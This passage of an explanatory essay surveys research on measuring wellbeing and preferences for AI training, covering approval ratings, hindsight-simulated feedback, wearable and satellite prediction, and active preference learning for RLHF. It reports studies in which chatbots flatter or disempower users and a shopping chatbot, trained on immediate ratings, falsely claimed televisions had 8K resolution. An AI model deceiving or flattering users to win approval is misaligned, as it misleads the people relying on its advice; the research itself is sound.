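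These ratings don't prove that riskier answers cause higher approval. People who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who want validation might give thumbs-ups more readily. The classification is also rough. Claude's severity ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

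Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little as the sets grew. The reward model was less biased towards such answers than one would expect from the thumbs data, but it did not discourage them either.

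### Trials and surveys of wellbeing

None of these ratings measures how people fare afterwards. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure this. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, and whether their use of it had become a problem.

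The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of the chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the trial can show whether one version causes more loneliness than another. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, so this could mean that chatting makes people lonely or that lonely people chat more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without one.

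Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. In one, people readily followed the chatbot's personal advice. A company that recorded only how often people followed the advice would have counted this as a success.

Surveys can reach many more people but provide weaker evidence about causes. A survey can find that people who use a chatbot as a companion are lonelier than others even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that half of them use an AI companion, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 29% of companion users will be lonely, against 15% of non-users. Users could still be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbot had helped them a little.

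To learn whether Tom's chatbot harms people like him, researchers would have to offer it to some of them at random but not others, then ask both groups about their lives months later. The trial would need thousands of people if the average effect were as small as the effects of social media ranking. The company would probably have replaced the model by the time the trial finished.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

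Developers could collect judgements later, when people know more, instead of measuring wellbeing itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that rating an answer straight away means predicting its consequences. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training on immediate ratings rewards it for raising people's hopes. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a separate AI model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the answer.

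They tested it on a chatbot that advises shoppers. In each case, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer did not. They scored the result from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. Someone who needed an 8K television and paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

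With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customer's real score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and the real score rose together, and the chatbot truthfully said no option met the requirement. The researchers changed only the feedback, so the experiment is strong evidence of its effect in this setting. But the customers and judges in the training data were also AI models. In a separate online study with humans, people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight made better purchases and were more satisfied.

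The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false promises. But errors in the simulation can still teach it to give bad advice.

Hindsight is easiest to simulate when the outcome is a fact that software can check, such as a television's resolution. Simulating Tom's next three months would require predicting how his brother would respond to a call and how Tom would feel about it. Developers could instead wait and survey the real Tom, but if the chatbot had convinced him that his brother was toxic, he might still be grateful for its advice.

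### The case for respecting choices

Even if behaviour, approval and later judgement can all mislead, a company should be cautious about deciding for itself what is good for Tom, mainly because people may have good reasons to choose something that makes them less happy. A student may pick a practical career over an enjoyable one so that she can support her parents, and a system that maximised reported happiness would override her choice. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes, and that scientists have misunderstood what people want.

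Companies also have no obvious right to choose the goal. Facebook asked its users which interactions were meaningful, but not whether they wanted it to pursue their wellbeing. The Partnership on AI post warns of paternalism here, but admits that it is unclear how anyone could put such a question to billions of people. Sharma and colleagues add that a chatbot may disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the aim is to help. They also accept that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

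This defence is most convincing when people know what they are choosing. The shopper did not know she was buying a television without 8K, because the chatbot had lied to her. Correcting the lie respects her choice better than counting the sale as evidence of what she wanted.

Choices also depend heavily on what a company offers by default. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Meta can't tell from these choices which default people would have wanted.

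Asking people about their own habits would help. Benjamin and colleagues asked many of their participants both which option they would choose and which one they would want themselves to choose. A chatbot company could put the second question to Tom in the daytime, after telling him that its product tends to agree with whoever is complaining. If he still wanted to spend forty minutes with it every night, the company would have little reason to overrule him.

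## Inferring how people feel from sensor data

Asking Tom every evening how he feels would soon annoy him, but his phone and a wristband could record him all day without interrupting. If software could work out his mood from this plentiful sensor data, the data might replace self-reports, which are scarce. Researchers have tried to predict many things this way, from the wealth of African villages to a student's stress at a given moment. Predictions tend to be less accurate for feelings than for physical things, but accuracy also depends on the quality of the labels, and some physical facts are harder to predict than moods.

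### Fitting a small model to a few labelled people

Researchers usually pretrain a large model on unlabelled wearable data, then fit a small add-on to data from the few people who have labels.

SensorFM, the Google health model built by Narayanswamy and colleagues, works like this. The pretrained model turns each day of Ruth's readings into a long list of numbers that describes the day's patterns. The researchers take the average and standard deviation of each number across all her days, then compress the result to 50 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀. The final step is a logistic regression:

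P(depressed) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀)))

The labels are used only to set the 50 weights and the constant b. The pretrained model has about 110 million adjustable numbers, far too many to learn from a few thousand labels. AI agents also tried more than 30,000 other designs for the final step. Nearly all the best designs cut the list to between 50 and 100 numbers, most likely because labels were scarce.

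*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model from Apple, pretrained on hourly data from about 162,000 people and tested on 57 health-related tasks. This model learns to give similar descriptions to different weeks from the same person, rather than to fill in missing readings.

### Wealth from satellite images

Satellite images show roads, buildings and electric light, but not the inside of a house. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) used images of about 70,000 African neighbourhoods covered by the Demographic and Health Surveys to train and test a model that predicts each neighbourhood's average score on a wealth index. The index runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets, such as a television, a car or a flush toilet, to 100 for one with all of them. On neighbourhoods left out of training, the model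 reached an R² of 0.75, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range in eight recent papers.

Oparina and colleagues' best model of life satisfaction had an R² of 0.32, even with hundreds of survey answers about each person. The comparison favours the models that used satellite data, though, because they predicted neighbourhood averages rather than scores for individual households.

Predictions with an R² of 0.75 are also less precise than that figure suggests. The typical error is still half, or √(1 − 0.75), of what it would be if the model predicted the overall average everywhere. Pettersson and colleagues calculated a range for each neighbourhood, then used labelled neighbourhoods that the model had not seen to adjust the ranges so that 90% would contain the true score. The median range was 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, a range of that width runs from 18.1 to 46.8, or from households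 with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

Errors of this size matter if an aid agency wants to find every neighbourhood that scores below 20. If it relied on the model's single best guess, the agency would miss 20% of the poor neighbourhoods and wrongly include 13% of the others. Pettersson and colleagues therefore let the model label a neighbourhood "indeterminate". With errors limited to 5% in each group, the model classified 69% of neighbourhoods and labelled the rest indeterminate.

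An agency could send interviewers only to places where the model's estimates are uncertain. In simulations for 17 countries, a version of this approach delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than surveying everyone or dividing the money equally. The approach requires a small, recent survey in each region, because a model's errors in one place or decade may not match its errors in another. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, also lists applying models across regions as a persistent problem.

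Burke and colleagues consider the shortage of labels a bigger obstacle than a lack of images, and they describe several ways to work around it. One team had fewer than 500 measurements of living standards in Africa. It first trained a model to predict each place's night-time brightness from daytime images, since brightness is a rough sign of wealth and satellites record it everywhere. The model learned which landscape features go with economic activity, and the team then needed only a simple regression to predict living standards.

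Poor labels can also make a good model look bad. Burke and colleagues describe a model that estimated maize yields in Uganda from satellite images. Its estimates had an R² of only 0.25 when compared with samples cut from a small part of each field, but they matched the harvest from the whole field much better. The researchers could tell that the model was more accurate than the first test suggested because they had a better measurement to check it against.

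Burke and colleagues expect satellites to supplement ground surveys in most settings rather than replace them. They doubt that images will contribute much in the near term to measuring education or women's empowerment, which are less visible from above than wealth is.

### Heart disease and depression from a wristband

A wristband gives more direct evidence of a person's feelings than a satellite does, because it records the body's reactions. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared SensorFM with a simple model that used only each person's age, sex, body mass index and race. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it.

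| Condition | Labelled people | Simple model | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart condition (reported diagnosis) | 1,524 | 0.701 | 0.712 |
| Depression (questionnaire) | 4,241 | 0.653 | 0.726 |
| Anxiety (questionnaire) | 4,267 | 0.641 | 0.698 |

A device that measures the pulse surprisingly adds little for heart disease and more for depression, but the heart disease result is uncertain. Only 2.3% of the 1,524 people, about 35, reported a heart condition. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.701 and 0.712, and SensorFM may be better or worse at detecting heart disease than depression. The depression result is much firmer because about 1,240 people had high depression scores.

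For outcomes measured on a scale, SensorFM's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's age and 0.81 with their body mass index, compared with 0.45 for depression scores and 0.40 for anxiety scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the model explained about 85% of the variation in age but only 20% of the variation in depression scores.

Some physical facts were even harder to infer, including two measured by laboratory blood tests. The correlation was 0.29 for average blood sugar and 0.27 for triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Each test had fewer than 800 labelled people, which may have weakened the results. But a wristband also can't directly sense fat in the blood, and a physical fact can have little effect on the readings a device does take.

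An AUROC of 0.726 is useful for research but weak for judging individuals. Suppose the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without depression, and a clinic sets the threshold to catch half the cases. Out of 1,000 people like those in the study, 292 would have high depression scores, and the clinic would correctly flag 146. It would also flag about 140 of the other 708, so nearly half the people it flagged would be false positives. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend the predictions for screening and tracking, not as a substitute for diagnosis.

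Adding unlabelled data alone helped only slightly. When the researchers pretrained their largest model on data from five million people instead of 500,000, its average AUROC on the yes-or-no tasks rose from 0.746 to 0.752. Enlarging the model and the data together produced bigger gains, and they see no sign yet that this has stopped working. They still describe the shortage of good labels as a bottleneck.

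Each person in these tests had a single label for each condition. SensorFM therefore learned to tell people with high depression scores from people with low ones, which is different from detecting that someone feels worse today than yesterday. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

### Stress from one moment to the next

In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensors can follow changes in mood. They recruited students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, for about four weeks each time. The 282 students in the final data wore Fitbits, let an app record their phone use, and around seven times a day answered short questions about how they felt, which produced 53,139 reports.

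The researchers trained models to predict whether each answer would be high or low, split at the median of the training answers. The models used only sensor data recorded up to the moment of each report. The table shows the best AUROC for each question in three tests: predicting later reports from the same students, reports from new students in the same year, and reports from another year's group.

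| Question | Same students, later | New students | Another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal (how energised they felt) | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence (how pleasant they felt) | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Disturbance of what they were doing | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the models did only slightly better than chance with another year's group. Even these scores may be slightly inflated, because they come from the best of many methods for each question. Predictions of stress lost the most accuracy between the first and last tests, possibly because the same reading means different things in different people. A fast pulse might accompany worry in one student and cycling to class in another.

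The drop for another year's group doesn't prove that models get worse over time, because the researchers also changed the study between years. For example, they sent 15 requests a day in 2020 and 10 in 2022, and the students' phones and sensors differed too.

The gap between EmoPhone's results and SensorFM's 0.726 also doesn't show exactly how much harder moods are to detect than depression. SensorFM was pretrained on millions of people and could average many days of readings to predict one score. EmoPhone's models had far less data and had to predict a passing state, which people may also report less consistently.

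### Smiles on Mondays and Sundays

A Google study, *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025), seems to have done much better. It analysed 405,448 eight-second videos of 233 American adults. Over one week, the participants' phones filmed their faces with the front camera after they unlocked the screen. A neural network then scored how strongly they were smiling.

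The participants smiled least on Mondays and most on Sundays. Their average smile scores for each day of the week had a correlation of 0.92 with the happiness Americans had reported in a large Gallup poll. The pattern of their smiles over the day had a correlation of 0.80 with moods recorded in an earlier diary study.

One strength of the study is that people were usually looking at their phones in private, which makes polite smiles less likely. They had also agreed to research on heart rate and didn't know that anyone would study their smiles, so they had no reason to put on a cheerful face. However, they reviewed the videos before uploading them and could delete any they disliked.

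But the 0.92 correlation is based on only seven pairs of numbers. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.99, by a standard calculation that treats the days as independent. Many other things also follow the working week, such as the number of alarm clocks switched off each morning. That number might match the happiness poll just as well, but we would learn little from it about how any particular person felt.

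The happiness figures also came from different people, so Poh and colleagues did not compare anyone's smiles with their own account of their mood. They also subtracted each person's average smile score before looking for patterns, because some people smile much more than others. That makes sense for a study of weekly rhythms, but it means the results can't show whether people who smile more are happier.

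### Why averages are easier to predict than people

A group's average can follow a clear pattern even when its members are almost unpredictable. Suppose the day of the week shifts everyone's smiling slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while everything else in a person's life shifts it by a standard deviation of 1. If those other influences are independent between people, they mostly cancel out in an average. For a group of n people, the share of the variation that the day of the week explains is:

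0.1²/(0.1² + 1²/n)

For one person this is 1%, so we can predict almost nothing about her smiles from the day. For the average of 233 people it is 70%, and for 10,000 people it is 99%. The percentage rises because averaging cancels out what is particular to each person, even though no individual becomes more predictable.

People would smile more on average on Sundays, because most don't work then. But if Ruth, a bus driver, works every weekend and has Mondays off, Monday may be her best day even though it is the nation's worst. A system that relied on the national pattern would wrongly rate Monday as her worst day.

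Group averages are still useful to a statistical office, which wants to know how a country is doing and doesn't need to know about individuals. But if phones started showing funnier videos, everyone might smile more without being any happier with their lives. To detect this, the office would have to ask some of them how they felt.

### Checking answers against answers

*Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (Gao, Ananthan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 49 studies that used sensors to estimate mental states. Most of the studies treated self-reports as the truth that a model should reproduce. The paper contrasts this with software that recognises physical activities, such as walking, with 83% to 100% accuracy. Researchers can label walking data by watching the person, which they can't do for a feeling such as loneliness.

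Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the reliance on self-reports. Errors in the answers limit any model's score, but they probably don't fully explain the results. If the depression questionnaire were only as reliable as the lowest estimate for life-satisfaction questions, 0.59, a perfect prediction of everyone's usual level would still correlate at √0.59, or 0.77, with their answers. SensorFM reached 0.45. Either the readings contain too little information about depression or the model has not yet learned to extract it.

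Relying on self-reports has a second consequence, which better technology would not remove. Suppose men and women are equally depressed, but men's answers score two points lower because they are reluctant to admit it. Wearable readings differ between the sexes, so the model can learn to predict lower scores for men. It then appears accurate when researchers test it on new people, because the men among them also underreport. A model that added the missing two points would be closer to the truth but do worse on the test.

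A sensor model trained and tested on self-reports can't show that those reports are wrong in general. It can identify an odd answer, such as when a participant reports being "very happy" but her sensor data for that day resembles the data from all the days she called miserable. The only evidence against that answer, though, is her other answers.

Researchers avoided this problem with the Ugandan maize by weighing the whole harvest, but there is no equivalent measurement for feelings. Although a clinician's diagnosis may be more careful than a questionnaire, it also depends largely on what the patient says. Researchers could instead use a physical measure such as heart rate as the label, but even a perfect prediction of Ruth's pulse wouldn't show whether good news or a near miss had raised it.

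Burke and colleagues describe another approach that could help. The Ugandan researchers also checked how closely yields tracked fertiliser use and soil quality, and found that satellite estimates of yield tracked them about as well as samples cut from the fields. Researchers could similarly compare how well a sensor model and people's own answers predict who will resign or take sick leave. If the sensor model predicted these better, it would be picking up something that the answers miss, though not necessarily a feeling. A wristband could also predict sick leave by detecting an infection.

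### Better sensors and personal models

Today's results could still improve. SensorFM's AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.726 for depression and from 0.634 to 0.698 for anxiety between its smallest version, pretrained on the least data, and its largest. SensorFM uses minute-by-minute summaries, which leave out very quick movements and the variation between individual heartbeats. Finer readings might reveal more, but they would use more battery power and storage. Erturk and colleagues found that adding their model of daily behaviour to an existing model of raw pulse signals improved its predictions on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not test pretraining on raw signals, so newer methods may do better on EmoPhone too.

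Personal models are another promising option. EmoPhone's models did best on students whose earlier reports were in the training data, and Poh and colleagues found that the link between walking and smiling varied considerably from person to person. A system trained on data about how Ruth's body reacts to stress could avoid mistaking the effects of climbing stairs for worry. It might do better still if its inputs included her recent answers, which EmoPhone's models did not receive.

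But a personal model has to be trained on that person's own reports of how they feel. EmoPhone's test on the same students used the first 60% of each student's reports for training, or very roughly 65 to 130 answers per person. Many people would not answer that many questions to set up a wristband, and they might have to answer more after a new job or an illness. Cameras and screen recordings could supply some of the missing context, but Poh and colleagues warn that such technology could also be used for surveillance or manipulation.

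A wristband might ask Ruth fewer questions if it asked only when it was unsure, as the satellite method does with villages. Pettersson and colleagues note that their method works with any model that has suitable labelled data to check against. But at EmoPhone's current accuracy, this approach would save few questions. With an AUROC of 0.598, and assuming bell-shaped scores of equal width and the same 5% limit on errors in each group, the band could classify only about 15% of moments. It would get a third of those wrong and would have to ask Ruth about the other 85% of moments.

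## Choosing which judgements to collect, and from whom

A wristband that asks Ruth about her mood only when its estimate is uncertain uses a simple form of active learning, which means choosing the questions whose answers are likely to improve a model most. Developers can choose which preference judgements to collect in the same way. If one well-chosen comparison improves a reward model as much as ten random ones, a company can buy a tenth as many. Recent experiments have found savings from more than tenfold to none, and in the largest of them AI models, not people, supplied the answers.

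### Three guesses about Ruth

Suppose a chatbot company has three guesses about what Ruth wants in a letter to her manager. She may care only that it is short, only that it is warm, or only that it is firm. Each guess is a candidate reward function with a starting probability of one third. Ruth is shown two drafts and picks one. If only one draft has the quality she cares about, she picks it 95% of the time. Otherwise, she picks at random.

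Before showing her anything, software scores each possible pair of drafts by its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer if her reward function were known)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the software's uncertainty about which draft Ruth will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with exact knowledge of what she wanted, because the choice is hard for her too. The table gives the chance that she picks the left-hand draft under each guess.

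| Left draft against right draft | Wants short | Wants warm | Wants firm | Overall | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, cool, firm against long, warm, mild | 95% | 5% | 95% | 65% | 0.65 bits |
| Short, cool against long, warm (equally firm) | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.48 bits |
| Two drafts that differ by one synonym | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Under all three guesses, Ruth is equally likely to give either answer to the last question, so the software can't predict her answer or learn anything from it. The first question is the most informative, even though its answer is the most predictable.

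Suppose Ruth picks the short, firm draft. The software multiplies the probability of each guess by the chance that she would pick that draft if the guess were right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Wants warm" falls from 33% to under 3%, and the other two guesses rise to 49% each. To separate those two, the software next offers a short, mild draft against a long, firm one. If she picks the short one, "wants short" rises to 93%.

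In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) applied this method to robots, with candidate reward functions that weigh features of the robot's movement. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so their algorithm picks the best next question each time. They proved that, under ideal conditions, asking about three times as many questions this way as the best possible sequence contains guarantees at least 95% of the information from that sequence.

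They also worked out when to stop asking questions. The developer sets the minimum number of bits each question must be expected to provide, and the algorithm stops once no question meets its minimum. After Ruth's two answers, only 0.45 bits of uncertainty remain, so if the minimum is 0.5 bits per question, the software should stop. The developer decides how many bits justify taking a minute of her time.

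### Hard questions and useless ones

Volume removal, a popular older method, favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. In practice the method mostly avoided such questions because its search rarely found the highest-scoring one, but it still asked questions that were too hard. If a robot's only information is that its user prefers some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, it would ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which she can't tell apart.

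The researchers tested both methods on 15 people with two simulated tasks and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the software learned from those questions. These judgements came from real people, though the groups were small.

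Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about close calls, which seems to contradict this. They aim to predict the winner of every pair. Suppose the score gap between two answers (first minus second) is between 1 and 5. The first answer wins anywhere in that range, so another question is unnecessary even though the range is wide. If the gap for another pair is between −0.5 and 0.7, the range is narrower, but either answer could win. Their rule picks the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it excluded zero.

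The rule assumes that every pair has a winner. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, it could use up many questions without finding a winner.

An algorithm can also target the right uncertainty but choose comparisons that don't reduce it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good answer, A, and two equally poor ones, B and C. Some algorithms favour answers whose quality relative to A is uncertain, so they keep choosing B and C for people to compare. Comparing B with C reveals nothing about how either compares with A. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for an extremely long time. To avoid it, they compare an answer from the chatbot's current version with one from its previous version.

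### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The researchers trained a language model with nine billion parameters, from Google's Gemma family, on up to 200,000 requests about subjects such as writing, coding and science. They compared their algorithm with "offline" RLHF, which collects all the choices first, then trains a reward model and finally the chatbot. The new algorithm works through the requests in batches of 64 and updates both models after each batch. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it performed as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000, measured by how often each chatbot's answers beat those of the original model on 1,000 new requests.

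The algorithm has three new components. The first, an "affirmative nudge", prevents the collapse in performance that tends to occur after a period of continuous updating. In training, the reward model estimates the chance that one answer beats another. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely if that chance is above 50% and less likely if it is below. The nudge adds a small positive constant to this signal, so an answer with an even chance becomes slightly more likely. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but produced worse chatbots.

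The second component, an epistemic neural network, estimates how uncertain the reward model's predictions are for lack of data. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. All are trained on the same choices, so their predictions should converge for familiar kinds of answer but still differ for unfamiliar ones. The small networks increase the model's size by less than 5%.

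Information-directed exploration, the third component, uses those differences to choose questions. The chatbot writes 16 answers to each request, which makes 120 possible pairs. The algorithm selects the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most. If every network predicts a 50% chance, as with two equivalent answers, the predictions don't vary and the algorithm won't select that pair. It would rank the three questions about Ruth's letter in the same order as information gain does. In one example, the request was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

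Choosing good questions accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. A version that updated continuously but picked pairs at random also did much better than offline RLHF.

Asghari and colleagues project that the saving will grow to 1,000-fold, with the new algorithm learning as much from a million choices as offline RLHF would from a billion. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extrapolated both. The experiment used 200,000 training requests, so the projection goes five times further than the data for the new algorithm and 5,000 times further for offline RLHF. A small error in the offline RLHF curve could change the 1,000-fold figure enormously.

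A simulator, rather than people, made all the choices in the experiment. It was a reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers, it scored both, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability that the first would be preferred, and picked the winner at random according to that probability. The same simulator evaluated the finished chatbots.

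The simulator's errors therefore matched the assumptions of the algorithm's reward model exactly. Real labellers also get tired, misread requests and disagree about what "helpful" means. The researchers used a large simulator so that its preferences would be more complex than the small chatbot, as people's preferences may be. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can learn one complex, consistent set of preferences from a tenth of the usual data, but it doesn't establish how many fewer judgements a company would need from real labellers.

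### Smaller savings, and none

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also reports large savings. The researchers collected answers to each request from 30 language models and used different rules to choose two for an AI judge to compare. They then trained a chatbot and a separate reward model on the judge's choices. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

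| Rule for choosing the pair | Chatbot, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small model against a large one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match the results of the full dataset, so choosing pairs carefully reduced the data they needed by much less.

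Choosing the most uncertain pairs to train the chatbot worked less well than choosing pairs at random, although a similar rule worked well for Asghari and colleagues. This is probably because the two teams used the answers differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the chatbot directly on the chosen pairs, and two answers of similar quality give it little to imitate or avoid. Asghari and colleagues used the answers to train a reward model, which then picked the best and worst of the 16 answers for the chatbot to learn from.

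The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the tests. Its rule uses no judgements and always treats the larger model's answer as better, yet it produced the highest chatbot score. Much of its lead came from one test, but the tests must still largely measure general competence, because the rule had no access to anyone's particular preferences.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active learning. The researchers trained four small chatbots, with up to seven billion parameters, on pairs judged by AI and chosen either at random or by one active method. The active method gave no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it learned from random pairs.

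Oh and colleagues suggest that comparisons between a modern chatbot's own answers are already informative, so careful selection adds little. Their answers all came from the chatbot being trained, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose answers from 30 models of very different ability. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't rule out savings from a better one. A company would still be wise to try random selection first, since it costs almost nothing.

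### Whom to ask

A company that wants its chatbot to suit many kinds of people must also decide whose judgements to buy. Suppose it wants to know which of two letters each of 100 bus drivers prefers, but can afford to ask only ten and uses an AI model to predict the other answers. The model's expected error is 0.25 for each of the 90 day drivers and 0.24 for each of the ten night drivers. Asking a driver removes the error for that driver.

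The company would make its predictions most accurate on average by asking ten day drivers and no night drivers, which removes 2.5 points of error in total. Asking the ten night drivers instead would remove 2.4 points and leave no errors for the smaller group. This bias towards the larger group can be stronger when one answer also improves predictions for similar people, because an answer from a large group then helps more people.

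Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proved that this problem can be severe. Even when a company can afford to meet a minimum standard for every group, maximising average accuracy may leave one group far below it. Their alternative, welfare-aware preference acquisition, ranks possible questions roughly by:

expected error removed × group weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

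Current accuracy is one minus the average error in the data about that person. The developer sets the group weight and ρ. When ρ is 1, the last factor disappears. When it is −5, an improvement for someone whose accuracy is 0.75 counts about twice as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90. As a person's accuracy improves, their priority falls.

The software has to estimate errors before anyone answers, so it checks a small model's predictions against the average of three larger ones. Suppose the small model gives Tom a 90% chance of preferring the left-hand letter and the larger models give him 40%. The expected error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49. If the larger models also say 90%, it is 0.09. But if all four models are confidently wrong about night drivers, the estimated error will be low and the company will rarely ask those drivers.

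Ding and colleagues tested the method on written profiles of imaginary people with synthetic preferences. They revealed 20% of the answers and kept the small model's predictions for the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the resulting data for the profiles from Africa. The priority group was a random tenth of the profiles.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
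| No answers revealed | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, aiming for the best average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, double weight for priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Prioritising a group did little harm to everyone else. But aiming for the best average already helped the worst-served people a great deal, so the neglect that the theorem allows hardly appeared in this data. Without a priority group, changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-served by less than 0.3 points in all four regions tested.

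The choice of priorities mattered even less after training. Chatbots trained on the mixed data achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true answers would have produced. In the two regions where the researchers varied the priorities, accuracy for the people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 points. A developer who wants to help a neglected group can't assume that collecting more of its answers will be enough.

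Choosing respondents can also help with surveys of real people. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) tests a system that picks both questions and respondents, then predicts the answers of the people it doesn't ask. On two sets of survey answers, the system's predictions were more accurate than those made when respondents were chosen at random. When half of the respondents were available to question, the gains were largest for the people whose answers were hardest to predict.

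### Asking for more than a choice

A developer can also learn more from each person by asking for a more detailed answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison of two options provides at most one bit of information. Picking the best of four drafts provides up to two bits, and ranking all four provides up to 4.6. But ranking takes longer, and someone who is unsure about the middle places will add noise. An "about equal" button is an easier improvement. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, it reduced the number of wrong answers because users no longer had to guess between options they couldn't tell apart.

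A correction contains information about what went wrong and when. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it to change its path. The researchers matched 30 points on each corrected path with points on the robot's planned path, and treated the corrected point in each pair as better. They also assumed that, until the person stepped in, each moment was slightly worse than the one before.

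A single correction therefore yields dozens of comparisons, though they overlap, like those from a ranking. Comparisons from after the interruption were particularly good for working out where the person wanted the object. Those from before it were better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined both did well at each task, including for people who weren't in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

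Ruth's edits to a draft could be useful in a similar way. If she deletes a paragraph of apologies, the company learns which part she disliked, which a click on the other draft would not reveal. She could also write a letter herself as a demonstration. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons. However, demonstrations take more effort, and many people use a chatbot because they don't want to write the letter themselves.

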